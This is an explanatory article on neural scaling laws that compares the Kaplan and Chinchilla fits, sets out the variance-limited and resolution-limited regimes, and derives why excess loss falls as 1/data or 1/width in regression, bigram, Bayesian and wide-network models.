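# Scaling laws for generalisation in overparametrised neural networks: which exponents are universal and which depend on data and architecture

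## What is a scaling law, and when is its exponent universal?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates the error of a trained neural network to the resources used: the number of training examples, the size of the network, or the amount of computation. Researchers find such laws by training many networks at different scales and fitting a curve, usually a power law, to the results. The exponent of this power law, called the scaling exponent, determines how quickly the error falls as the resource grows. In some settings the exponent is the same for almost any network and dataset, and in others it varies a good deal.

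A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts them at random values and changes them in small steps to lower the average error on a set of examples. The test loss, L, is the average error on new data from the same source. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its error on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token.

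Some of this loss never goes away. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, and some photographs carry the wrong label. The irreducible loss is the part of the test loss that no amount of data, model size or training removes. If x stands for the resource that grows, a scaling law has the form

L(x) = L_∞ + A · x^(−α)

Here L_∞ is the limit that the loss approaches, L − L_∞ is the excess loss, α is the exponent and A is the coefficient. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the excess loss is a straight line. The exponent determines its slope, and the coefficient determines its height. L_∞ equals the irreducible loss only if nothing else limits the network's performance. For example, the loss of a small network levels off above the irreducible loss even with unlimited data.

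To halve the excess loss, x has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). When x is the amount of data, that means twice as much data for an exponent of 1 and 1,024 times as much for an exponent of 0.1.

| Exponent α | Growth in data that halves the excess loss | Growth in data that cuts it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
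| 0.07 | about 20,000 times | about 190 trillion times |

Measured exponents tend to fall in the lower rows. In an early broad survey, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of each dataset, choosing the best network size for each subset. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 for models that predict words to 0.35 for image classifiers, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The power law did not hold for very small datasets, where the networks did no better than guessing. It should also stop holding once the loss reaches its irreducible level, though the team reached that level only in toy problems.

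The exponent also depends on the error measure. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its first five guesses could be right. Two exponents are therefore comparable only if they describe the same error measure.

### The published laws for language models

The best-known scaling laws concern transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Writing N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they found that the loss fell as N^(−0.076) when data was plentiful and as D^(−0.095) when the model was large. With the best use of a compute budget C, it fell as C^(−0.050). Doubling the number of parameters therefore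 multiplied the loss by 0.95. They joined the first two laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^(α_D)

The joint fit gave α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103, with N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13.

Kaplan and colleagues chose this formula for three reasons. First, changing how text is split into tokens should rescale the loss by an overall factor, which the formula can absorb into N_c and D_c. Those two constants therefore have no fundamental meaning, while the exponents stay the same. Second, the formula had to reduce to the separate laws when either N or D became unlimited. Third, they wanted the loss of a model of fixed size to approach its plateau in whole powers of 1/D, though they admitted that this requirement had weaker theoretical support. The formula therefore has two quite different data exponents. The loss falls as D^(−0.103) when model size is effectively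 unlimited, but when model size is fixed, the gap to the plateau closes as 1/D, an exponent of 1.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28 (they wrote α and β for the two exponents), and a later refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gave somewhat different constants. The term E is the irreducible loss, which they identified with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample. Both exponents are below 0.5, the reference value the team took from theory. People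 call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the exponents 0.076 and 0.34 comes from whether the fit separates out the irreducible loss, which is 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.076 by fitting the whole loss with no irreducible term, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 describes only the excess. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula puts the loss at 2.46 for 100 million parameters and 2.04 for a billion. A plain power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.08. The close match to 0.076 is partly luck, because the studies also used different text and training schedules.

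Small differences in exponents have large practical consequences. Under the 2020 law, the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Under the 2022 law, it was to increase both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their 2022 law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power of compute plus an irreducible loss to smaller runs, which used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

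### Overparametrised networks

A network is overparametrised when it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Many image classifiers meet this definition, but Chinchilla, which had twenty training tokens for every parameter, was far from overparametrised. Overparametrised networks matter to the theory of scaling because they often predict new data well, which the older theory of learning gave no reason to expect.

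*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the older theory treats learning as choosing a function from a class. The capacity of the class measures how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on the training examples as on new ones, whatever distribution the data came from. A low training error is then good evidence of a low test error. This guarantee weakens as the capacity grows, and for a network with far more parameters than examples it no longer limits the test error. Statisticians therefore took a perfect fit to the training data as a sign that a model had probably memorised noise.

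Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that training can make large networks memorise pure noise. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. With the same training settings as before, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images approached 90 per cent, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same networks classified new images well. Low capacity therefore cannot explain why these networks generalise, even if capacity counts only the functions that training can reach.

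None of this contradicts the older theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems establish when a guarantee exists for every possible source of data, and that a network without that guarantee may still do well on the particular data it is given. They also describe double descent, in which the test error falls as networks grow, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

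The same gap explains why theory predicted the wrong exponents. Many classical results with exponents of 0.5 or 1 assume either that the number of examples far exceeds the model's capacity or that some function in the model class is exactly right. Hestness and colleagues judged such assumptions too strict for real applications. When they fail, the structure of the data can influence how fast the error falls.

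### Infinitely wide networks

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and the width w of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Theorists often let the width grow without limit, which makes the mathematics easier because the sum over a huge number of neurons behaves predictably, even though each neuron starts out random. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which describes a real volume of gas well.

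The starting weights (the parameters that connect neurons) must be smaller in wider networks to keep those sums from growing without bound. How quickly the last layer's starting weights shrink with width determines which of two limits the network approaches.

If the weights shrink as 1/√w throughout, the result is lazy training. Each weight moves by a negligible amount, but there are so many weights that the output still changes substantially. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for a model that behaves like its linearisation around the starting point, a straight-line approximation in the parameters. The network's features, the quantities its inner layers compute from an input, stay as they were at the random start, and training only changes how the network combines them. A function called a kernel, which gives the similarity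 of any two inputs, then fully determines what the network learns.

If the last layer shrinks faster, as 1/w, the inner weights must move further to produce the same change in the output, and the features adapt to the task, which is called feature learning. Simon and colleagues compare the contrast to bending metal, where a small force deforms the metal without changing its internal structure and a larger force permanently rearranges that structure.

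The distinction also appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 200-neuron network is trained to match the output of a three-neuron network. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

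Lazy networks are much easier to solve, and theorists can compute their test loss from the kernel and the data. But they are less realistic, and often need more examples than real networks do. According to *Statistical Properties of Training &amp; Generalization* (2026), feature learning helps mainly when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task. An exponent that holds for lazy networks may therefore fail for networks that learn features.

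### What "universal" means

The word "universal" comes from the physics of phase transitions. As water under pressure heats up towards its critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero. Close to that point, the difference is proportional to a power of the remaining distance in temperature. Water has the same exponents as liquid helium, as *Quantum phase transitions* notes, although their critical temperatures are very different. Magnets with a single preferred axis also share these exponents. *Critical adsorption at chemically structured substrates* describes the coefficients of the power laws, which physicists call amplitudes, as usually non-universal.

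Different systems can share exponents because most microscopic detail stops mattering at larger and larger scales. A few general properties still matter, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, and systems that agree on these form a universality class. Physicists call an exponent universal when the systems in a class share it, and there are many classes. *Theories of Matter* (2010) reports that superfluids have different exponents from water at its critical point and belong to the same class as another kind of magnet.

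For neural networks, too, an exponent is universal if it stays the same across a stated class of datasets and architectures, even if the coefficient changes. People often confuse three separate claims when they don't state the class.

The weakest claim is that power laws are common. Hestness and colleagues found a power-law region in every domain they tested, and later studies of language models found the same pattern. This claim is about the shape of the curve, so it could hold even if every dataset had its own exponent.

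A stronger claim is that the exponent does not depend on the architecture. The 2017 survey supports this within each domain. Two different kinds of recurrent network, trained to predict words, both had exponents within about 1 per cent of 0.066. Changing the training algorithm for a character-level model lowered the curve by about 5 per cent but barely changed its slope. Coefficients still matter, because at so small an exponent, lowering the loss by 5 per cent would otherwise take about 1.7 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. But these comparisons cover only a few successful designs, which are a narrow class.

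The 2017 survey is evidence against the separate claim that the exponent does not depend on the data, since the exponents for text and images differed about fivefold. Two results from language models support the claim less than they appear to. Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the same power of N when they tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text, but they had trained all of those models on one dataset. Their result shows that improvement carries over to other text, but leaves open what training on other text would do. Hoffmann and colleagues did train on two other datasets, one of web pages and one of computer code, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, close to their main result. However, that power is the ratio α_D/(α_N + α_D), which would stay the same if both exponents doubled, so similar values do not show that the exponents themselves are similar.

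An exponent can also be independent of both data and architecture. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found an exponent of 1 across architectures and datasets when they fixed either data or model size and let the other grow large. They measured model size by width in deep networks. When they instead increased the scarcer resource, the exponents depended on the data. Changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponents, while merging the labels into broader categories had no effect.

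## In which regimes does test error fall with data and model size?

Whichever is scarcer, data or parameters, is the bottleneck and sets a level that the loss cannot fall below. Bahri and colleagues (preprint 2021; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* 2024) distinguish four scaling laws by which resource is the bottleneck and which one grows. In the table, ≫ means "much larger than".

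| Resource that grows | Model size is the bottleneck (D ≫ N) | Data is the bottleneck (N ≫ D) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Variance-limited: the loss tends to a plateau set by the model size, and the gap closes as 1/D (exponent 1) | Resolution-limited: the loss tends to the irreducible loss, and the excess falls as D^(−α_D), where α_D depends on the data |
| Model size | Resolution-limited: the loss tends to the irreducible loss, and the excess falls as N^(−α_N), where α_N depends on the data | Variance-limited: the loss tends to a plateau set by the amount of data, and the gap closes as 1/w (exponent 1) |

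Let L(D, N) be the test loss averaged over random starting weights and random draws of the training set, with ∞ standing for a resource that is effectively unlimited. The variance-limited laws describe how the loss approaches a plateau:

L(D, N) − L(∞, N) ∝ 1/D

L(D, N) − L(D, ∞) ∝ 1/w

The resolution-limited laws describe how the plateaus themselves fall as the bottleneck eases:

L(∞, N) − L_∞ ∝ N^(−α_N)

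L(D, ∞) − L_∞ ∝ D^(−α_D)

"Variance" refers to the slight differences in a network's predictions that arise by chance from the choice of training set and random start. This variance shrinks in proportion to 1/D or 1/w. "Resolution" refers to how finely a network can divide the space of inputs. With more examples or parameters, it can divide the space into smaller regions, and the number of dimensions in which the data vary determines how fast those regions shrink.

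An overparametrised network is in the right-hand column, so it follows two of the four laws. Its loss is resolution-limited in data, with an exponent that depends on the dataset, and variance-limited in width, with an exponent that should be 1 for any dataset.

### Width and parameter count

The width law has a different exponent when model size is measured by the number of parameters, N, instead of the width, w. In a deep network of fixed depth, every neuron in one hidden layer connects to every neuron in the next, so N grows as w². A gap to the plateau that shrinks as 1/w therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and halving it requires doubling the width, which quadruples the number of parameters.

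A random feature model has a hidden layer of fixed random features, and training adjusts only the last layer's weights. Each feature has one such weight, so N equals w and the gap closes as 1/N. In both random feature models and deep networks, the number of units that the network averages over determines the variance, so an exponent of 1 in a random feature model and an exponent of 1/2 in the parameters of a deep network both correspond to a gap that closes as 1/w.

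The parameter count grows as the square of the width only when connections between hidden layers make up most of the network. A network with two hidden layers of width w that takes CIFAR-10 images (3,072 numbers each) as input has 3,072w weights in its first layer and w² in its second, so its parameter count grows roughly in proportion to w until w reaches a few thousand.

The conditions for the two variance-limited laws also differ. Bahri and colleagues predict the 1/D law when D is much larger than N, and the 1/w law when w is much larger than D. The second condition is far stricter than overparametrisation, because a deep network can have many more parameters than examples even when its width is much smaller than the number of examples.

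### The experiments

To observe the 1/D law, the team needed datasets far larger than the networks, so they trained networks with about 1,000 parameters. Most of these networks were fully connected, with layers eight neurons wide, and one was convolutional, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The team averaged neighbouring pixels to reduce the number of inputs, and computed every training step from the whole training set with a small learning rate. The data included several image collections and artificial data labelled by another network. Most runs used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and one used squared error. Each point on the curves was an average over 20 random training sets. Seven of the eight exponents were between 0.98 and 1.02, and the other was 1.10.

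To test the 1/w law, they trained networks with two fully connected hidden layers on only 100 examples, varying the width from 64 to 11,585 neurons per layer. The runs again covered both losses, as well as two activation functions. The six exponents ranged from 0.98 to 1.03.

To estimate the plateau in this second experiment, the team used the loss of the linearised network, which they subtracted from the loss of the real network for each of 50 random starts. They chose it because an infinitely wide network is known to train exactly like its linearisation at small learning rates. The quantity that fell as 1/w was therefore the gap between a network and its own linearisation at the same width. This is a slightly indirect measure, since a linearised network of finite width has not quite reached the infinite-width limit either.

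The resolution-limited experiments used more realistic image classifiers. A 28-layer convolutional network, ten times the standard width, had data exponents of 0.26, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.58 on four datasets. Architecture and training were the same for all four, so the choice of dataset alone changed the exponent by more than a factor of two. When the team varied the width of a 10-layer network, the exponents in width ranged from 0.34 to 0.62, and the equivalent exponents in parameters are about half as large. In both experiments the team plotted the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part, so label errors could have made the measured exponents somewhat too small.

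The team also reproduced all four laws in random feature models, where they could derive the results. A "teacher" function combined a large pool of features with random weights, and a "student" model that had only some of those features learned from the teacher's answers. The inputs were eight versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each at a different level of detail. Bahri and colleagues obtained these exponents:

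| Law | Trained networks | Random feature models |
|---|---|---|
| Data grows, model size is the bottleneck | 0.98 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Model size grows, data is the bottleneck | 0.98 to 1.03 (in w) | 1.14 to 1.15 (in N) |
| Data grows, data is the bottleneck | 0.26 to 0.58 | 0.34 to 1.22 |
| Model size grows, model size is the bottleneck | 0.34 to 0.62 (in w) | 0.34 to 1.31 (in N) |

The exponent of 1.14 to 1.15 for the random feature models barely changes between datasets, as the theory requires, but it is clearly above 1, probably because the models were not large enough. In one exactly solved random feature model, the gap is proportional to D/(N − D), which approaches 1/N scaling only when N is far larger than D. At eight features per example, it falls with a local exponent of 1.14.

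The resolution-limited exponents reach 1.22 and 1.31, so an exponent near 1 is not enough to show that a model is variance-limited. It also matters whether the exponent stays the same when the data change, and whether the loss is approaching a plateau that the other resource can lower.

One later attempt to reproduce the variance-limited exponents failed. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) reported exponents of about 0.5, rather than 1, for both data and model size. The team trained small networks on growing datasets and increasingly wide networks on small datasets, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the clothing-image dataset Fashion-MNIST. Measuring model size in parameters instead of width would turn an exponent of 1 into 0.5, but that could not explain the data exponent. The team suspected that differences in learning rates and starting weights caused the discrepancy.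 They also used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, whereas Bahri and colleagues had used plain gradient descent. The exponent of 1 therefore has good support under carefully controlled training but less under commonly used methods.

Nikolaou and colleagues also found that the two variance-limited settings differ inside the network. They measured the effective rank of the network's kernel, roughly the number of independent directions in which the network learns. This rank rose as they widened a network trained on little data, levelling off at large widths, and fell as they gave a small network more data. They explain the fall by suggesting that a small network has to drop the less useful directions when the data contain more than it can represent. In a 2023 conference talk, *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Bahri classified the regimes by the mechanism behind the scaling.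 At the finer level of the kernel's effective rank, the two laws with exponent 1 have different mechanisms.

### One network in all four cases

A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of width w and one output has about w² + 101w weights. If there are 10,000 training examples and the width starts at 10, the network has 1,110 weights and model size limits the loss. Widening the network therefore lowers the loss at the resolution-limited rate, with an exponent that depends on the data.

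At a width of about 62, the network has as many weights as there are training examples. Around this width it becomes able to fit every example, and the test error may rise temporarily, as in double descent. At larger widths, the amount of data limits the loss, which starts to level off. The 1/w law is certain to describe the remaining gap only at widths well above 10,000. Between 62 and 10,000, the network is overparametrised, but the argument for exponent 1 does not strictly apply, so a fit to that range could give a different exponent.

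Now suppose the width stays at 1,000, which gives 1.1 million weights, and the number of examples, D, grows from 100. At first, the amount of data limits performance, and the loss falls as D^(−α_D). This continues until D is comparable to the number of weights, or until the finite width begins to matter, if that happens earlier. With many millions of examples, model size limits performance. The loss approaches its plateau for a width of 1,000, and the gap between them shrinks as 1/D.

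An exponent of 1 here means that progress from adding data is ending, even though it would normally mean faster progress than an exponent of 0.3. If the plateau is 0.20 and the loss at 10 million examples is 0.24, doubling the data reduces the loss to 0.22, and doubling it again reduces it to 0.21. More data cannot take the loss below 0.20, but widening the network can, because it lowers the plateau.

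### Two directions of scaling

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) argues that resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling are both present in the same network, although the name "four regimes" suggests that a network is in only one regime at a time. Every network has one resource that is the bottleneck and another that is not. Increasing the bottleneck gives resolution-limited scaling, and increasing the other resource gives variance-limited scaling. In the table above, the column shows which resource is the bottleneck, and the row shows whether the bottleneck or the other resource is increased.

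Atanasov and colleagues instead define regimes by which source of error is largest. In random feature models, the error can come mainly from parts of the target that the model has not yet learned, from a penalty that training places on large weights, or from noise in the labels. When parameters outnumber examples, it can also come mainly from the random choice of features. Each case has its own exponents. For example, if an overparametrised model fits noisy labels exactly and the penalty is negligible, the error due to noise stays about the same as data grows, so its exponent is 0. A stronger penalty, reduced at a suitable rate as data grows, makes the exponent positive. The four-way table puts these two cases in the same cell because both involve an overparametrised model and a growing amount of data.

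Their analysis also shows that comparing N with D does not always identify what limits the loss, because the randomness of the features can dominate the error long before the number of examples reaches the number of parameters. Suppose the variance of the inputs along their k-th most important direction falls as 1/k² and the target is smooth enough. With a million features, the formulas imply that feature randomness starts to dominate at around 100 examples, up to a constant factor. Beyond that point, the data exponent drops from 4 to 1 and doubling the number of features halves the error, even though features vastly outnumber examples. Averaging the predictions of many models with different random features removes the error caused by this randomness.

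In these models, the width exponent is 1 when the random weights that produce the features are spread equally over all directions. If they are moderately concentrated in some directions, the exponent falls below 1, and if they are strongly concentrated, part of the variance remains even at infinite width. Other researchers have measured width exponents different from 1 in networks that learn features, but Atanasov and colleagues could not say whether concentrated weights were the cause.

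### Large models in practice

Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited laws closer to how people train real networks. With a fixed budget, adding to a resource that is already plentiful helps little, so people tend to increase model size and data together.

For Chinchilla itself, the model-size term of the Chinchilla law contributes about 0.08 to the excess loss and the data term about 0.16. The data term is larger even though tokens far outnumber parameters, so the counts alone would wrongly suggest that model size is the bottleneck. A large language model trained this way is best described as resolution-limited in both resources at once. None of the four idealised laws covers this case, because each assumes that one resource is effectively unlimited.

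A small model trained on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter moves towards the left-hand column, where more data should only close the gap between the model's error and its limit with unlimited data. The two published formulas differ on how fast this gap closes. In the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it eventually shrinks as 1/D, so doubling the data halves it. In the Chinchilla formula, it shrinks as D^(−0.28) at every ratio of data to parameters, so doubling the data removes only 18 per cent of it. The Chinchilla formula's good fit is not evidence against the 1/D law, because its data exponent cannot change when data becomes plentiful.

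## Why does the error approach its limit as 1/data or 1/width?

Both variance-limited laws come from averaging. Training on D examples averages over D random draws, and a layer of width w combines w neurons with random starting weights. The average of n independent random numbers typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A trained network therefore differs from its limit by a small random error δ, which shrinks as 1/√D or 1/√w.

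The test loss depends on the square of this error. With a single parameter θ, a smooth loss near the limit is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + L′(θ)·δ + ½·L″(θ)·δ²

where L′ and L″ are the slope and curvature of the loss. Over many training sets or random starts, positive and negative values of δ nearly cancel, so the middle term almost disappears. What is left of it is itself of order 1/D or 1/w. The last term cannot cancel, because δ² is never negative, and its average also falls as 1/D or 1/w. The data and the architecture affect the slope, the curvature and the spread of δ, and so they change the coefficient but not the exponent.

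### More data

For fixed parameters, the training loss is an average of D individual losses. Its expected value is the population loss, the average loss over the distribution that the data come from, and its variance is the variance of one individual loss divided by D. The variance of the training loss's gradient is also proportional to 1/D.

Let θ* be the setting that minimises the population loss, H the matrix of second derivatives there, and g the slope of the training loss at θ*. The population loss has zero slope at θ*, so g is pure sampling noise, of size 1/√D. Training to the minimum ends at a nearby setting θ̂ where the training slope is zero, which means g + H(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ 0. Hence

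θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹g

Putting this displacement into the loss and averaging over training sets gives

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≈ tr(H⁻¹G) / (2D)

Here G is the covariance of the slope for a single example, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. H and G contain everything specific to the problem, and D appears only as 1/D.

Bahri and colleagues extend the argument to training that stops before the minimum. If every step uses the whole training set, the final parameters are a smooth function of the sampling noise. The population loss may still have a slope at the stopping point, so the loss of a single run can differ from its limit by order 1/√D. Only the average over many training sets follows the 1/D law. They also calculated the coefficient of this law for random feature models, but it contains averages of products of four features and is cumbersome to evaluate.

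### Least squares

Ordinary linear regression shows how quickly the law sets in. Suppose each example has N input numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise of variance σ². Least squares chooses the N weights that minimise the squared error on the training set. If X is the D × N matrix of training inputs, the estimated weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ around the true ones. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is exactly Σ⁻¹/(D − N − 1). The test error weights these mistakes by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹, and the excess loss is

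L − σ² = σ²N / (D − N − 1), for D > N + 1

With σ² = 1 and N = 100, the exact excess compares with the simple law N/D as follows:

| Examples D | Exact excess | N/D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.010 | 0.500 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.1112 | 0.1000 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01010 | 0.01000 | 1.01 |

The ratio in the last column, D/(D − N − 1), is also the local exponent, because it is the slope of the exact curve on logarithmic axes. A straight line through the first two rows has an exponent of 1.37, and one through the last two has an exponent of 1.04. An experiment with only a few examples per parameter would therefore measure an exponent well above 1, even though the exponent is exactly 1 in the limit.

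The coefficient σ²N depends on the problem. Doubling the noise variance or the number of parameters doubles the excess. If the target is not linear, the part the linear model cannot fit behaves like extra noise. This is why the random feature models of Bahri and colleagues followed the 1/D law even though their labels had no noise.

The excess also depends on the distribution of the inputs. According to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case. As N and D grow with γ = N/D fixed, the excess for Gaussian inputs tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is a lower bound for other input distributions. For some degenerate distributions, the average excess is infinite.

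### Counting word pairs

The same law appears in a simple language model, a table of the probabilities that one word follows another. The obvious way to learn the table is to count adjacent word pairs in the training text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) calculated the loss of this method as a baseline for transformers.

Take a single distribution first, with V possible outcomes and probabilities π_a. The observed share of outcome a has variance π_a(1 − π_a)/D. Expanding the logarithm in the loss divides each squared error by 2π_a, so the excess is approximately

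Σ_a (1 − π_a) / (2D) = (V − 1) / (2D)

In the full table, each word v has its own row. A word that makes up a fraction p(v) of the text provides about p(v)·D examples for its row. If k_v different words can follow it, the excess loss in that row is (k_v − 1)/(2p(v)D). Rows for rare words are less accurate, but new text uses them less often by the same factor, so p(v) cancels in the average over rows:

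L − L_∞ ≈ Σ_v (k_v − 1) / (2D)

The sum equals the number of free parameters in the table, so the excess is N/(2D). The general formula above gives the same value for any well-behaved model that can represent the true probabilities and uses the logarithmic loss, because G then equals H.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, with nodes in place of words. A table of transition probabilities for these walks has 98,392 free parameters, so estimating it by counting transitions over 10 million steps should leave an excess loss of about 0.005.

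Real text needs much more data before the law holds, because the formula assumes that each possible word pair has occurred many times. The web text they used contained about 130 million different pairs, but only about 33 million of them occurred more than five times. With too little data, much of the error comes from pairs that are rare in the training data, and the loss can fall with a different exponent. A pair with a count of zero would give an infinite loss if it appeared in new text, so in practice the counts need smoothing.

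### When many parameter settings are equally good

The derivation for data uses the inverse of H, which exists only if the loss curves upwards in every direction from θ*. Statisticians call a model regular if it has a single best setting with this property, and singular otherwise (*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, 2012). Neural networks are singular. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) concludes that almost all learning machines are singular, since layers or hidden variables are enough to make them so.

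Sumio Watanabe proved that the 1/D law still holds in Bayesian learning, which makes predictions by averaging over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the data. The excess loss is λ/D plus smaller terms, where λ, the learning coefficient, equals N/2 for a regular model and is often much smaller for a singular one.

Let K(θ) be the population loss at parameter setting θ minus the minimum population loss. After D examples, the weight of θ has been multiplied by about e^(−D·K(θ)) relative to the best setting, so only settings with K below roughly 1/D keep significant weight. The volume of this region shrinks as D^(−λ). If the model predicts the examples one at a time, its total loss exceeds the best possible by about minus the logarithm of this volume, which is λ log D. The excess loss on the next example is the rate at which this total excess grows with D, which is λ/D.

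In a regular model, the region is a small ellipsoid whose radius shrinks as 1/√D in each of N directions, so its volume shrinks as D^(−N/2). In a singular model, the region stretches along the flat directions, so its volume shrinks more slowly.

We can work out λ for a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). If the true function has this form with a and b both nonzero, the data determine both parameters, λ is 1 and the excess is 1/D. If the true function is zero, any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 fits it exactly. These settings form a cross along the two axes, and λ is 1/2. The excess is then 1/(2D), so changing the target halves the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent.

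Where sets of perfect settings cross, as they do here, the error also approaches the 1/D law slowly as D grows. The expansion in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) has a second term in log log D, which lowers the excess error by 1/(D log D) in this case. With a million training examples, this reduction is still 14 per cent of the main term.

Few networks allow such an exact calculation. Kurumadani (*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, 2024) notes that exact learning coefficients are known for particular singular models, such as linear regression with a weight matrix of limited rank, but that no widely applicable method exists. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) describes how the theory extends to targets the model cannot represent, by measuring the excess error relative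 to the closest model it can represent. For singular models, this extension requires a further condition that does not always hold. Watanabe's theorem also does not directly cover ordinary trained networks, because gradient descent ends at one setting of the weights instead of averaging over many.

### More width

The kernel of a lazily trained network is a sum over all parameters:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_k ∂f(x)/∂θ_k · ∂f(x′)/∂θ_k

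Two inputs are similar if small changes to the same parameters alter the network's output f on both. With squared error and very small steps, the output on an input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i)·(f(x_i) − y_i)

where the sum runs over the training examples x_i and their labels y_i. In a wide network, Θ is effectively an average over w random neurons, so at the start of training it differs from its infinite-width value by about 1/√w.

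Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, worked out how this fluctuation affects the test error. A random change in the kernel changes the trained network's predictions by an amount of the same order. Let f̄ be the average prediction over all random initialisations, and δf one network's deviation from it. The average squared error of single networks is then the squared error of f̄ plus the average of δf². The second term falls as 1/w, and *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) attributes the generally worse performance of finite lazy networks, compared with infinitely wide ones, to this term.

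Averaging the outputs of n independently initialised networks divides the average of δf² by n. This does not remove all of the gap, because the mean output f̄ also depends on width and differs from its infinite-width value by an amount of order 1/w. With limited data, the infinite-width network is not at the minimum of the test loss, so this shift can raise or lower the loss by an amount that is also of order 1/w.

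Part of the shift comes from the kernel moving during training. Earlier work bounded this movement by 1/√w. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, tightened the bound to 1/w, using a graphical method that physicists developed for averages over Gaussian variables. For a linear network with one hidden layer, each factor of the output, or of one of its derivatives, contributes 1/√w, and each closed loop in the graph represents a sum over neurons and contributes w. The average kernel has two factors and one loop, so it does not depend on width. The kernel's rate of change has four factors and at most one loop, which gives w/w² = 1/w.

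They checked the rule on networks with three hidden layers, with widths from 128 to 8,192 and 1,000 random starts at each width. The kernel's rate of change should scale as w^(−1), and the fitted exponents were −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 for three activation functions. They also derived an explicit formula for the 1/w correction to the predictions throughout training. The formula closely matched the results from networks trained on two classes of handwritten digits.

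The general rule remains a conjecture, though Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for deep linear networks and for some non-linear ones, including those with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The rule gives only an upper bound and doesn't determine the coefficient, which can be zero, so a quantity can shrink faster than the bound. In Dyer and Gur-Ari's tests, one quantity with a bound of 1/width fell at that rate with the tanh activation, but as 1/width² with linear and ReLU activations.

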